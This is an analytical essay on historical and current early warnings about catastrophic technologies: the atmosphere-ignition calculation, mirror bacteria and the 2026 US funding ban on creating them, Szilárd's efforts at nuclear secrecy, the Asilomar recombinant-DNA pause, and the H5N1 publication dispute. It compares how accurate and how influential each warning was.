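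They looked for ways they might be wrong. A bomb over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, which contain hydrogen, so they checked reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen and found that these would add little. They could not rule out a more complicated kind of burning. They also noted that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by asking for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

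This paper appeared a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, so the decision to go ahead must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation. Inside Science reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the test. Hundreds of later atmospheric nuclear explosions, some thousands of times more powerful, are consistent with their conclusion.

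In 1954, physicists at the same laboratory expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their arithmetic was correct, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium in the fuel, which they assumed would contribute almost nothing. The atmosphere calculation could have failed in the same way, but it had several separate margins, so one mistake probably would not have reversed the answer.

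### Why researchers wanted mirror bacteria

Many molecules, called chiral molecules, come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms have the same atoms and bonds, but no rotation turns one into the other. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed building blocks. Enzymes and the receptors on cells recognise molecules by shape, so they often fail to recognise the mirror version. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but can't metabolise it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

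Every chiral molecule in a mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness from its counterpart in existing life. Evolution can't turn existing life into mirror life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Mirror bacteria will therefore exist only if people make them.

Some researchers had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. They were curious whether such life was possible, and they could see uses for it. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that enzymes in the body quickly break down ordinary protein-like drugs but not their mirror images, so the mirror versions could work for longer. Chemists already make mirror molecules, but mirror bacteria might make them in bulk or even serve as living treatments.

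On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had hoped to create mirror life, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A few people had raised the danger before, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly, and Oxford and Cambridge researchers did not include mirror life in the list of technological risks they drew up in 2014.

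Most of the group started out sceptical. According to the Straits Times article, their own analysis changed their minds, rather than an accident, and it relied mostly on existing experiments and established biology. The group included chemists, immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, who rarely have a reason to share findings. The body can't easily break down a mirror molecule. This makes it a good drug, but the same property looks much worse in something that multiplies.

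*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the warning as one about an existential risk to humanity. The *Science* article is more careful. In it, Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and fatally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't give a probability. IFLScience reported that Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, told reporters there was not yet enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

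### The chain of reasoning

The worst outcome could happen only if seven things were true. The table separates what people have observed from what Adamala and colleagues infer.

| Step | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria find food | Many ordinary bacteria, such as *E. coli*, grow well on nutrients that have no handedness | Enough of these nutrients exist in many natural environments and inside animals |
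| They enter the body | Ordinary bacteria regularly cross the skin, gut and lungs through small injuries and leaks | Mirror bacteria would cross too |
| They escape immune defences | Enzymes have trouble cutting up mirror proteins, which don't reliably cause the body to make antibodies | Whole mirror cells would escape many defences of humans, other animals and plants |
| They cause serious disease | Nothing directly | Unchecked growth inside tissue would do harm and might kill |
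| They survive outdoors | Nothing directly | Natural viruses could not infect them, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not harm them |
| They spread widely | Invasive species with few natural enemies can spread fast | Mirror bacteria could do the same, and evolve as they went |
| Countermeasures fail | Nothing directly | Nobody could apply mirror drugs or viruses across whole ecosystems |

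A story with seven uncertain steps can easily sound more likely than it is. If the steps were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all seven would be about 48%. At 70% each, it would be about 8%. But these steps aren't independent. Mirror bacteria are expected to escape immune cells, viruses and predators for the same reason, their reversed handedness, so evidence that they would escape one makes it more likely that they would escape the others. Some steps could also fail without removing the danger. A mirror bacterium that infected only a few species, or lived in only a few habitats, could still do permanent damage.

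The inference that natural viruses could not multiply in mirror bacteria is probably the most reliable. A virus that infects bacteria needs the cell's machinery to read its genes, and a mirror cell's machinery could not read natural genes. The inference from mirror proteins to whole mirror cells is much less certain, and the rest of the medical argument depends on it.

The body has two main systems of defence. The innate system responds within hours to molecular patterns that many microbes share. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, explains that virtually all the known patterns are chiral (left- or right-handed), so their mirror versions would be unlikely to trigger this response. Immune cells also rely on chiral molecules to find, swallow and digest microbes. The adaptive system learns to recognise new invaders and is much more flexible, so it should in principle be able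 to bind to mirror molecules. However, its strongest responses need help from T cells, which inspect fragments of proteins, and enzymes do not easily cut mirror proteins into fragments.

Some natural bacteria provide a partial test of the body's defences against mirror life. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that some ordinary bacteria, including the anthrax bacterium, have coats containing right-handed amino acids. An experimental vaccine made from the anthrax coat material led the body to produce antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria, so the body has some defence against mirror material. But the antibodies came without help from T cells, and Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that people should rely on such responses to survive. An anthrax bacterium is also natural under its coat, so the rest of the immune system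 can still recognise and digest it.

*Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* found in simulations that existing antibiotics bind less well to mirror targets, as theory predicts. By symmetry, though, the mirror image of an antibiotic should bind to a mirror target exactly as well as the original binds to a natural one. Doctors might therefore be able to treat patients if someone had made the mirror drugs in time, but they could not treat forests, insects and soil. The technical report, quoted by the journalist Micah Hanks, concludes that releasing mirror viruses might reduce the peak number of mirror bacteria but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the large and irreversible harms. That judgement depends more on the scale of the problem than on doubt that a mirror virus would work.

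Researchers could try to build in a safeguard, for instance by making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would reduce the chance of escape. But evolution or human error could defeat it, laboratory accidents happen even at the highest level of containment, and other people who learned the method could leave the safeguard out.

### Objections and replies

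*Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* argues nearly the opposite about immunity, that reversed handedness would weaken a mirror bacterium more than its host. Blood contains a set of proteins called complement, one branch of which is always active and attacks any surface that doesn't display the body's own protective proteins, without needing to recognise a particular microbe. Ordinary disease-causing bacteria survive because they have enzymes and blockers whose shapes fit complement proteins. In a mirror bacterium these would have the wrong shape, so on this view complement should destroy it.

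*Microbial Primer* says that parts of the complement system in blood could still work against mirror bacteria. Nobody knows whether they would be enough without the signals that normally activate other defences. Researchers can learn a good deal about this by exposing mirror molecules to blood, without making a living mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues recommend studies of this general kind. But a reassuring result would not rule out danger to plants, which have no complement. If mirror bacteria killed crops and forests, people would be in serious trouble even if their own blood protected them from infection.

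It is also uncertain whether mirror bacteria could infect anything. Many germs attach to cells or poison them with proteins that fit particular molecules in the host, and mirror versions of those proteins would not fit. British government science advisers thought that reversed handedness might hinder some kinds of infection as well as help the bacteria avoid immunity, according to the Russian-language news site Kz24. Adamala and colleagues argue that a bacterium may not need such proteins to cause harm if nothing stops it from growing. People with severe immune deficiencies can die from bacteria that are harmless to everyone else, which shows that bacterial growth alone can kill. But these patients lack defences against natural bacteria, and their deaths don't show that a healthy person would be equally helpless against mirror bacteria.

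Other critics think it is too soon to worry. Adamala and colleagues themselves say the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would need major advances and large investments. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, which many governments could easily afford. Most of the detailed work on treatments could probably wait, as Ord's argument about nearsightedness implies. But a decision not to build the organism is easiest now, before companies have invested in the technology and young scientists have built careers on it. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that favours acting early.

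A more practical worry is that restrictions could stop useful research. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they want most work on synthetic cells of natural handedness to continue. They would restrict work that aims at mirror bacteria and prevent the production of a few key precursors. Regulators may find this distinction hard to apply. *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project description from the American research organisation RAND, says there is no established way to identify which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

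Deciding whether to create mirror bacteria themselves is easier, because they offer so little that people can't get in other ways. Suppose they would save drug makers $10 billion, and a disaster would cost about $16 trillion, as much as COVID-19 cost the United States. The expected loss would then exceed the savings if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 1,600. A lower chance would be hard to defend on present evidence, and the feared disaster is far worse than COVID-19. Imperiale and Casadevall applied questions they had developed for dangerous experiments on viruses, and concluded that creating mirror organisms failed the test.

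In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson says the scientists who assessed the risks of mirror life are inconsistent, because they have supported some experiments that make natural viruses more dangerous. But he doesn't dispute their conclusion. Scientists with opposing views on how to regulate virology can therefore agree about mirror life.

### From a warning to the first rules

The scientists behind the warning asked others to look for mistakes and planned a series of conferences, somewhat like the geneticists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. Wain-Hobson, who attended the one in Paris, reports that there were also discussions in Manchester and Singapore. Kz24 dates a conference at the National University of Singapore to 28 September 2026. In 2025, UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Some research funders said they would not pay for such work, and the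 US National Academies published proceedings on the subject. According to Kz24, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios spread among people or through the environment, with possibly catastrophic results.

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways. The first, according to its footnotes, includes "creation of mirror organisms". An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The change was easy to miss, and a RAND paper published eleven days later, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), stated that governments had not yet set out any policy response.

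The policy is a condition on federal funding and does not make creating mirror life a crime. A laboratory that takes no federal money can legally ignore it, although doing so may harm its chances of getting federal money later. The government acknowledges in the policy that only new legislation could stop everyone in the United States from doing such work. The policy generally allows research done only on a computer, but it applies once someone proposes to make the result. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, while another passage gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own.

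The US rules on ordering synthetic DNA have a similar gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, wants Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

Scientists' reactions to the July policy give some support to the worry about lost research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of dangerous pathogen research, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese magazine *Science and Technology Review*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies had suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Few of these critics were defending mirror bacteria. The problem is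 that the government put a narrow ban, which hinders science very little, into a broad and vague policy that may hinder it a lot.

RAND's *Mirror Life* presents a strategy, dated 31 July 2026, for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. Governments usually watch a technology develop and manage harms as they appear, but RAND's researchers think that approach can't work for mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* lists their reasons. There are few reliable early signs that someone is close to success, and the first success might also make containment impossible. The materials and skills exist in many countries, so secrecy would not protect anyone and might make rivals suspicious. The researchers therefore want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, above all China.

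The strategy takes the scientists' warning about mirror bacteria seriously and considers what follows from it, but it is not further evidence that the bacteria are dangerous. If complement turned out to kill mirror cells easily, much of the urgency would disappear. Some scientists would also accept less than a permanent ban. *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* argues that researchers should hold back until they have effective containment, which leaves open the option of going ahead later.

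### Theory, components and analogues

In both cases researchers relied on theory, experiments on parts of the system, and comparisons with similar events.

Physicists relied mostly on theory to assess whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The laws that govern how hot gas radiates apply to any bomb, and the danger depended on whether fusion would heat the gas faster than radiation cooled it. The physicists could replace each unknown quantity with an unfavourable guess and see whether the answer changed. Biology has few calculations of this kind. The symmetry of mirror molecules gives some firm results. For example, a mirror bacterium left alone with suitable food would grow exactly as well as its natural twin. But researchers have no equation for whether an immune system will clear an infection, so they cannot calculate a worst case in the same way. Even in physics, a calculation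 covers only the processes that somebody thought to include, as the Castle Bravo test showed.

Experiments on components can correct a theory without risking the catastrophe. Physicists could fire particles at a small nitrogen target, and immunologists can inject an animal with a mirror protein that is unable to reproduce. But a whole may behave differently from its parts. A single mirror protein doesn't damage tissue, but a growing colony of mirror bacteria might, and dying human cells release molecules of natural handedness that can set off inflammation. The immune system might therefore respond to the damage after missing the bacteria, but experiments on separate molecules can't show whether that response would help, come too late, or do further damage without killing any bacteria.

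An analogue shows how a whole system behaves, but that system differs from the one in question. The physicists had no natural analogue for a bomb, because nothing on Earth had ever heated a large volume of air to billions of degrees. Particle colliders, by contrast, could later be compared with cosmic rays. Mirror bacteria have closer analogues, but these conflict. A fungus that people spread around the world has contributed to the decline of about 500 amphibian species, so one microbe can devastate many hosts. However, most species that people carry to new places fail to spread. Choosing the right comparison requires knowing how much reversed handedness would help or hinder a bacterium in the wild, which is what is in doubt.

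In 1945 the physicists were able to test their answer by exploding the bomb. If mirror bacteria are dangerous, the corresponding test would cause the catastrophe. Researchers can still prepare without the organism. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, for example, proposes a detector that uses light whose direction of twist depends on the handedness of the molecules that emit it. Scientists can test such a detector on harmless mirror molecules. But as long as people heed the warning and don't make mirror bacteria, the claim that the bacteria would spread across the world must remain an inference.

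## What early warnings about nuclear weapons and genetic engineering achieved

Nobody knows yet whether the warning about mirror bacteria was correct or will do any good. Two older warnings are easier to judge because decades have passed. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear bomb in 1933, and in 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some genetic engineering experiments. People often cite both as successes. In 2015 Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a case study of each to check this account, and found it only partly true in both cases.

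### What Szilárd foresaw

In September 1933 Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled from Germany to London, realised that neutrons might start a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could hit two more nuclei, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After about 80 doublings the reaction would reach as many nuclei as a kilogram of uranium contains. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from this idea to the discovery of fission, nine to the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve to the dropping of the atomic bomb.

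Szilárd didn't know of any element that behaved like this, but he applied for a British patent in June 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein analyzes the application on his blog, Restricted Data. In Szilárd's main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, using pairs of bound neutrons that nobody had observed. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the process can't grow. In another example, beryllium releases two neutrons for each one that hits it, but the reaction uses up energy. An early draft named uranium and thorium as candidates, though Szilárd seems to have expected them to become radioactive rather than split.

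Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. An official with many similar proposals would have had no good way to pick this one out, because nobody yet knew about fission. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it.

Szilárd asked the British government to keep the patent secret, which it did until 1949. Historians differ on what he wanted from it. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes the patent as an attempt to control how other people used the idea. Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd mainly wanted British officials to notice the idea and pay for experiments. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military. Its main effect was on Szilárd, who had already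 thought about chain reactions for five years when other physicists first had a reason to think about them.

It may be lucky that nobody funded Szilard's experiments. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because success there might have given Germany the bomb first. Early research on the danger would have been hard to separate from research on the weapon.

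### Trying to keep fission secret

News of fission reached the United States in January 1939. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilárd had lost most of his lead over his colleagues.

Szilárd asked Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down something that would probably never happen, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

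On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie's laboratory about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

Szilárd and his friends then produced a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

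The French refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons. They believed in open science, wanted credit and funding, and couldn't believe that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted by a few refugees. They also thought a bomb was many years away, because they pictured one made from tons of natural uranium. A mistaken press report had also made it look as if the main result was already public in America. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction.

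That paper prompted physicists in Germany and Britain, and possibly some in the Soviet Union, to write to their governments. Weart thinks Szilárd's plan had come "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, it probably wouldn't have gained much time, because several people had already had the idea independently, American newspapers were discussing it, and German physicists could do the same experiments.

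Szilárd had more success with secrecy in 1940, when he asked for less. Fermi had measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it low enough to make carbon suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish the result, but an administrator at Columbia University persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later made the same measurement incorrectly and committed their reactor work to a much scarcer material. Szilárd also persuaded Louis Turner, at Princeton, to hold back a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. After another American team published a related discovery that June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee, without government involvement, to screen papers on fission. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject.

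MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein says the screening system gradually became the secrecy regime of the wartime bomb project, and he considers it Szilárd's most important achievement.

### The letter and the bomb project

In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Their letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, according to Physics World, though popular histories often treat it as the project's start.

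Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee that paid for some experiments. Ord finds that the United States spent about $15 million on nuclear work up to late 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the following three years. A calculation made in Britain led to the increase. In May 1939 a French physicist had estimated that an explosive chain reaction would take 13 to 44 tons of natural uranium, less than 1% of which is uranium-235. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only a pound or two. A British committee confirmed in 1941 that a bomb was practical and sent its report to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody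 had replied. He and others then persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush and his colleagues to act.

Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed if Szilárd and Einstein had never written. MIRI also finds no sign that the committee they prompted caused the later acceleration. Ord gives Szilárd more credit for starting the American commitment, but even in his account the work stalled for three years until the British intervened. The British had begun their own work partly because of the French paper whose publication Szilárd had tried to stop.

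Some people think Einstein's letter to Roosevelt did harm. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the fear of a German bomb was mistaken, since Germany decided in 1942 against a large bomb project, and that this fear sped up a dangerous technology. Einstein came to regard his part as the greatest mistake of his life. But if the letter hardly affected how soon the bomb was built, it can't have done much harm.

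The criticism applies better to the programme as a whole. In 1939 the fear was reasonable, because Germany held a secret meeting on fission that April and began military research straight afterwards. By late 1942, when the Americans started building factories for a bomb, the fear was out of date, but nobody on the Allied side knew it. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States did so little spying on the German project until late in the war. A small effort to check the original warning might have been very valuable.

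Scientists predicted what would follow the bomb more accurately, but had even less influence on it. Bohr, Bush and Szilárd all foresaw an arms race. In 1944 Bohr urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, but they decided to keep it secret and put him under surveillance. In 1945 Szilárd organised a petition asking the US to publish its surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. The petition probably never reached President Truman.

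Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that only the people making the decisions can reliably affect them. Lauro Langosco, who reviews their report in *Linkpost* (2022), accepts only the weaker claim that would-be advisers need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. His view seems right. Szilárd and Bohr had good access, but they were asking governments to give up an advantage in wartime, and better arguments might not have persuaded them.

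### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines pieces from different organisms. Around 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say he thought the experiment was dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

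In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from almost any two organisms. Scientists who heard his talk voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, including those whose scientists thought the pause was unnecessary.

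The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes a heated meeting that the organisers expected to end without agreement. On the last evening a law professor explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt somebody. This alarmed the scientists, and the next day a large majority of them backed a set of recommendations.

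The rules matched precautions to risk. They set four levels of containment and identified a further class of experiments that should not be done yet. Containment included both physical measures, such as better equipment and laboratory practice, and the use of weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made its version of the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

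The organisers intended the rules to change as evidence came in. Over several years, researchers made a huge number of recombinant organisms without serious harm, so the NIH relaxed the rules. By 1995, most such experiments were unregulated, and some good high schools taught them.

Asilomar is weak evidence about early research, because there was hardly any, but it is better evidence about what scientists can do quickly once a danger seems real. The scientists were worried about experiments they could do that year. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted the new method. Grace found no sign that earlier work on the problem had prepared them for it, although a debate about the ethics of genetic engineering had made some of them more ready to worry.

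### Three ways to judge Asilomar

Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the historian Luis Campos hears three competing stories about the conference: that it was a model of responsible self-government, that it disrupted good science for no reason, and that an elite group used it to avoid outside control.

The 1974 pause in some genetic engineering experiments could have been prudent even if the danger wasn't real, because scientists had little evidence either way and a small chance of a new epidemic could justify a seven-month delay. The Asilomar conference that followed also improved laboratory safety in general. The field had attracted many newcomers who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues.

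It is less clear that the rules would have worked against an extreme danger. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Grace also considers the effect of halving the rate at which organisms escape. If one escaped every month and gave people a stomach ache, this would prevent half the stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it would delay the disaster by about a month. A precaution that works well against ordinary harms can therefore be almost useless against an existential one.

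The hazards feared at Asilomar barely existed, so critics who call it a false alarm are right about the outcome. James Watson had signed the call for a pause but changed his mind before the conference, where he complained that nobody could even measure the risks. Experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known that the hazards were so small. Scientists at the time knew that altered microbes tend to be weak, but they didn't know that microbes constantly take up foreign DNA in nature.

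The warnings about genetic engineering did some harm, though probably a modest amount, and nobody seems to have measured the total. The pause delayed only some experiments, but strict containment rules slowed others for years afterwards. Stanley Cohen, who developed the method with Boyer, said that people at the conference were afraid to disagree. Baltimore thinks that concern about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more dangerous. Biotechnology still became a large industry, and the patent on Cohen and Boyer's method earned $250 million.

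The third criticism is that the organisers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Berg and Baltimore have defended the narrow agenda, arguing that scientists had no control over germ warfare and were unlikely to agree on ethics. This plausibly explains why the meeting reached a decision, but it doesn't show that anybody was dealing with the excluded questions elsewhere. One working group did call for a treaty against military uses.

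The people with the most to gain from the research also judged its safety. Berg, Watson and others noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. The organisers hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one, and the organisers edited their statement afterwards. In 1974 Baltimore described the meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead imposed its own ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

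Despite these criticisms, it was sensible to pause, grade the risks and relax the rules later, and the result might have been much the same if outsiders had taken part. But the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory accidents, so we can learn little from their success about handling deliberate misuse.

### What people said fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people met for another conference at Asilomar. The organisers invited many groups that had been absent in 1975, including social scientists, campaigners, Indigenous people and 60 young researchers. This time weapons were on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells, mirror life and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

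Several participants thought the old approach no longer suited the field. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that very few people could do genetic engineering in 1975, but the tools are now cheap and widely available. He has also come to believe that researchers shouldn't decide these matters alone. John Marken, who works on engineered microbes at Caltech, says the old rules assumed the organisms would stay indoors, while some researchers now want bacteria that live in concrete and repair its cracks.

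Berg had already doubted that the model would work again. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, quotes his explanation that the scientists of 1975 settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. Newer disputes involve more money and deeper conflicts of values.

The 2025 meeting had no single decision to make, and it produced 27 "entreaties", or requests for consideration, each of which needed the support of about 30 people. Cobb says the meeting still didn't discuss experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had raised the subject and it has caused some of the most bitter arguments in biology. Naomi Kosmehl, a participant whose critical account GMWatch published, met scientists who told her they wanted to move fast and didn't want to be governed. Inviting a wider range of people raised more questions but apparently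 made agreement harder.

### When research is itself the danger

Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Fermi's measurement of carbon was an information hazard in 1940. So were the plans for the bomb, but the most valuable secret may have been that a bomb was feasible. Ord argues that governments hesitated to spend heavily because they didn't know whether it was. Hiroshima showed everyone that it was, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

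Attempts to hide information can also reveal it. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists vanished from the journals. In 1945 the US government published a report on the bomb project, then removed one sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned that the missing sentence described an important problem with reactors.

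Published information sometimes goes unnoticed for years. A leading journal reported the American discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in 1940, but Soviet scientists noticed the report only three years later, after their spies drew attention to plutonium. This is a problem for anyone who wants to issue an early warning, because the warning also draws attention to such information.

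In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had engineered was unexpectedly deadly, which raised concern because mousepox is related to smallpox. They said they published partly to warn people that this was possible. Critics replied that the paper also described how to do it. Nobody has shown that a comparable change would work in a human virus, so it is hard to say whether publication made people safer or less safe.

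The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was larger. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits, and both papers appeared that year. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

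Defenders of the experiments argued that nature might produce such a virus anyway. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals. The experiments showed that it could, which gave governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Health officials could also watch for the dangerous changes in birds and act before a pandemic began. The defenders believed that publishing widely would help many more people defend against the virus than misuse it.

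Opponents answered that the benefits were smaller than supporters claimed. Few countries examine enough bird viruses, or do it quickly enough, to use such a list, and a change that is dangerous in one strain may do little in another. Researchers could study many of the same questions with harmless viruses or isolated proteins. The altered virus might also escape from the laboratory, even if nobody published anything.

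The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani tried to estimate that risk in 2014. They assumed a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Most such infections would probably not spread to anyone else, but one might start a pandemic. Fouchier objected that his laboratory took much stricter precautions than average, and put the risk far lower. Both sides extrapolated from accidents with other germs.

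The opponents seem to have the stronger case against experiments that create a new danger in order to study it. Defenders have to show that the knowledge is useful, that people will act on it, and that no safer experiment would provide it. The opponents need to show only a small chance of an accident, because the harm could be so large. But this argument doesn't apply to most early research, which doesn't create the danger it warns about.

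The company Asimov suggests asking whether a piece of work would remove a barrier that currently keeps people safe. In 2015, for example, scientists engineered yeast to make opioids. They calculated that a single dose would take thousands of litres of yeast, so publishing the work removed no real barrier at the time. For the flu virus, by contrast, the company thinks the barrier was largely knowledge. The answer can change as technology improves, so somebody has to keep asking.

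### Comparing the cases

| Warning | Lead time | Accuracy | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's patent, 1934 | 11 years before the first bomb | Right about chain reactions, wrong about the mechanism | A secret patent | Little, except to prepare Szilárd |
| Secrecy about fission, 1939–40 | 5 to 6 years | Right that a bomb was possible | Requests to colleagues, then screening of papers | Failed in 1939; in 1940 kept useful results from Germany |
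| Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | 6 years | Right about the bomb, wrong about how far Germany would get | A small committee | Probably little |
| Warnings of an arms race, 1944–45 | 4 to 5 years before the first Soviet bomb | Right | Private meetings and a petition | None visible |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Almost none | Mostly wrong | A pause, then graded rules | Safer laboratories, some delay to research |
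| Altered H5N1, 2011–12 | None, because the virus already existed | Still in dispute | Delayed publication and a voluntary pause | More scrutiny; the details became public |

In these cases, earlier warnings did not have more influence. The most effective actions came when the danger was close and concrete, and when a small group could act without asking a government to give something up. Berg's committee needed the cooperation of a few laboratories and their funders. Szilárd gained the cooperation of American physicists while German armies were conquering France, after failing with many of the same people a year earlier.

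Accuracy didn't bring influence either. The warning people followed most completely was largely mistaken, and they ignored the most accurate one. However, these cases are not a random sample, so generalising far from them would be a mistake.

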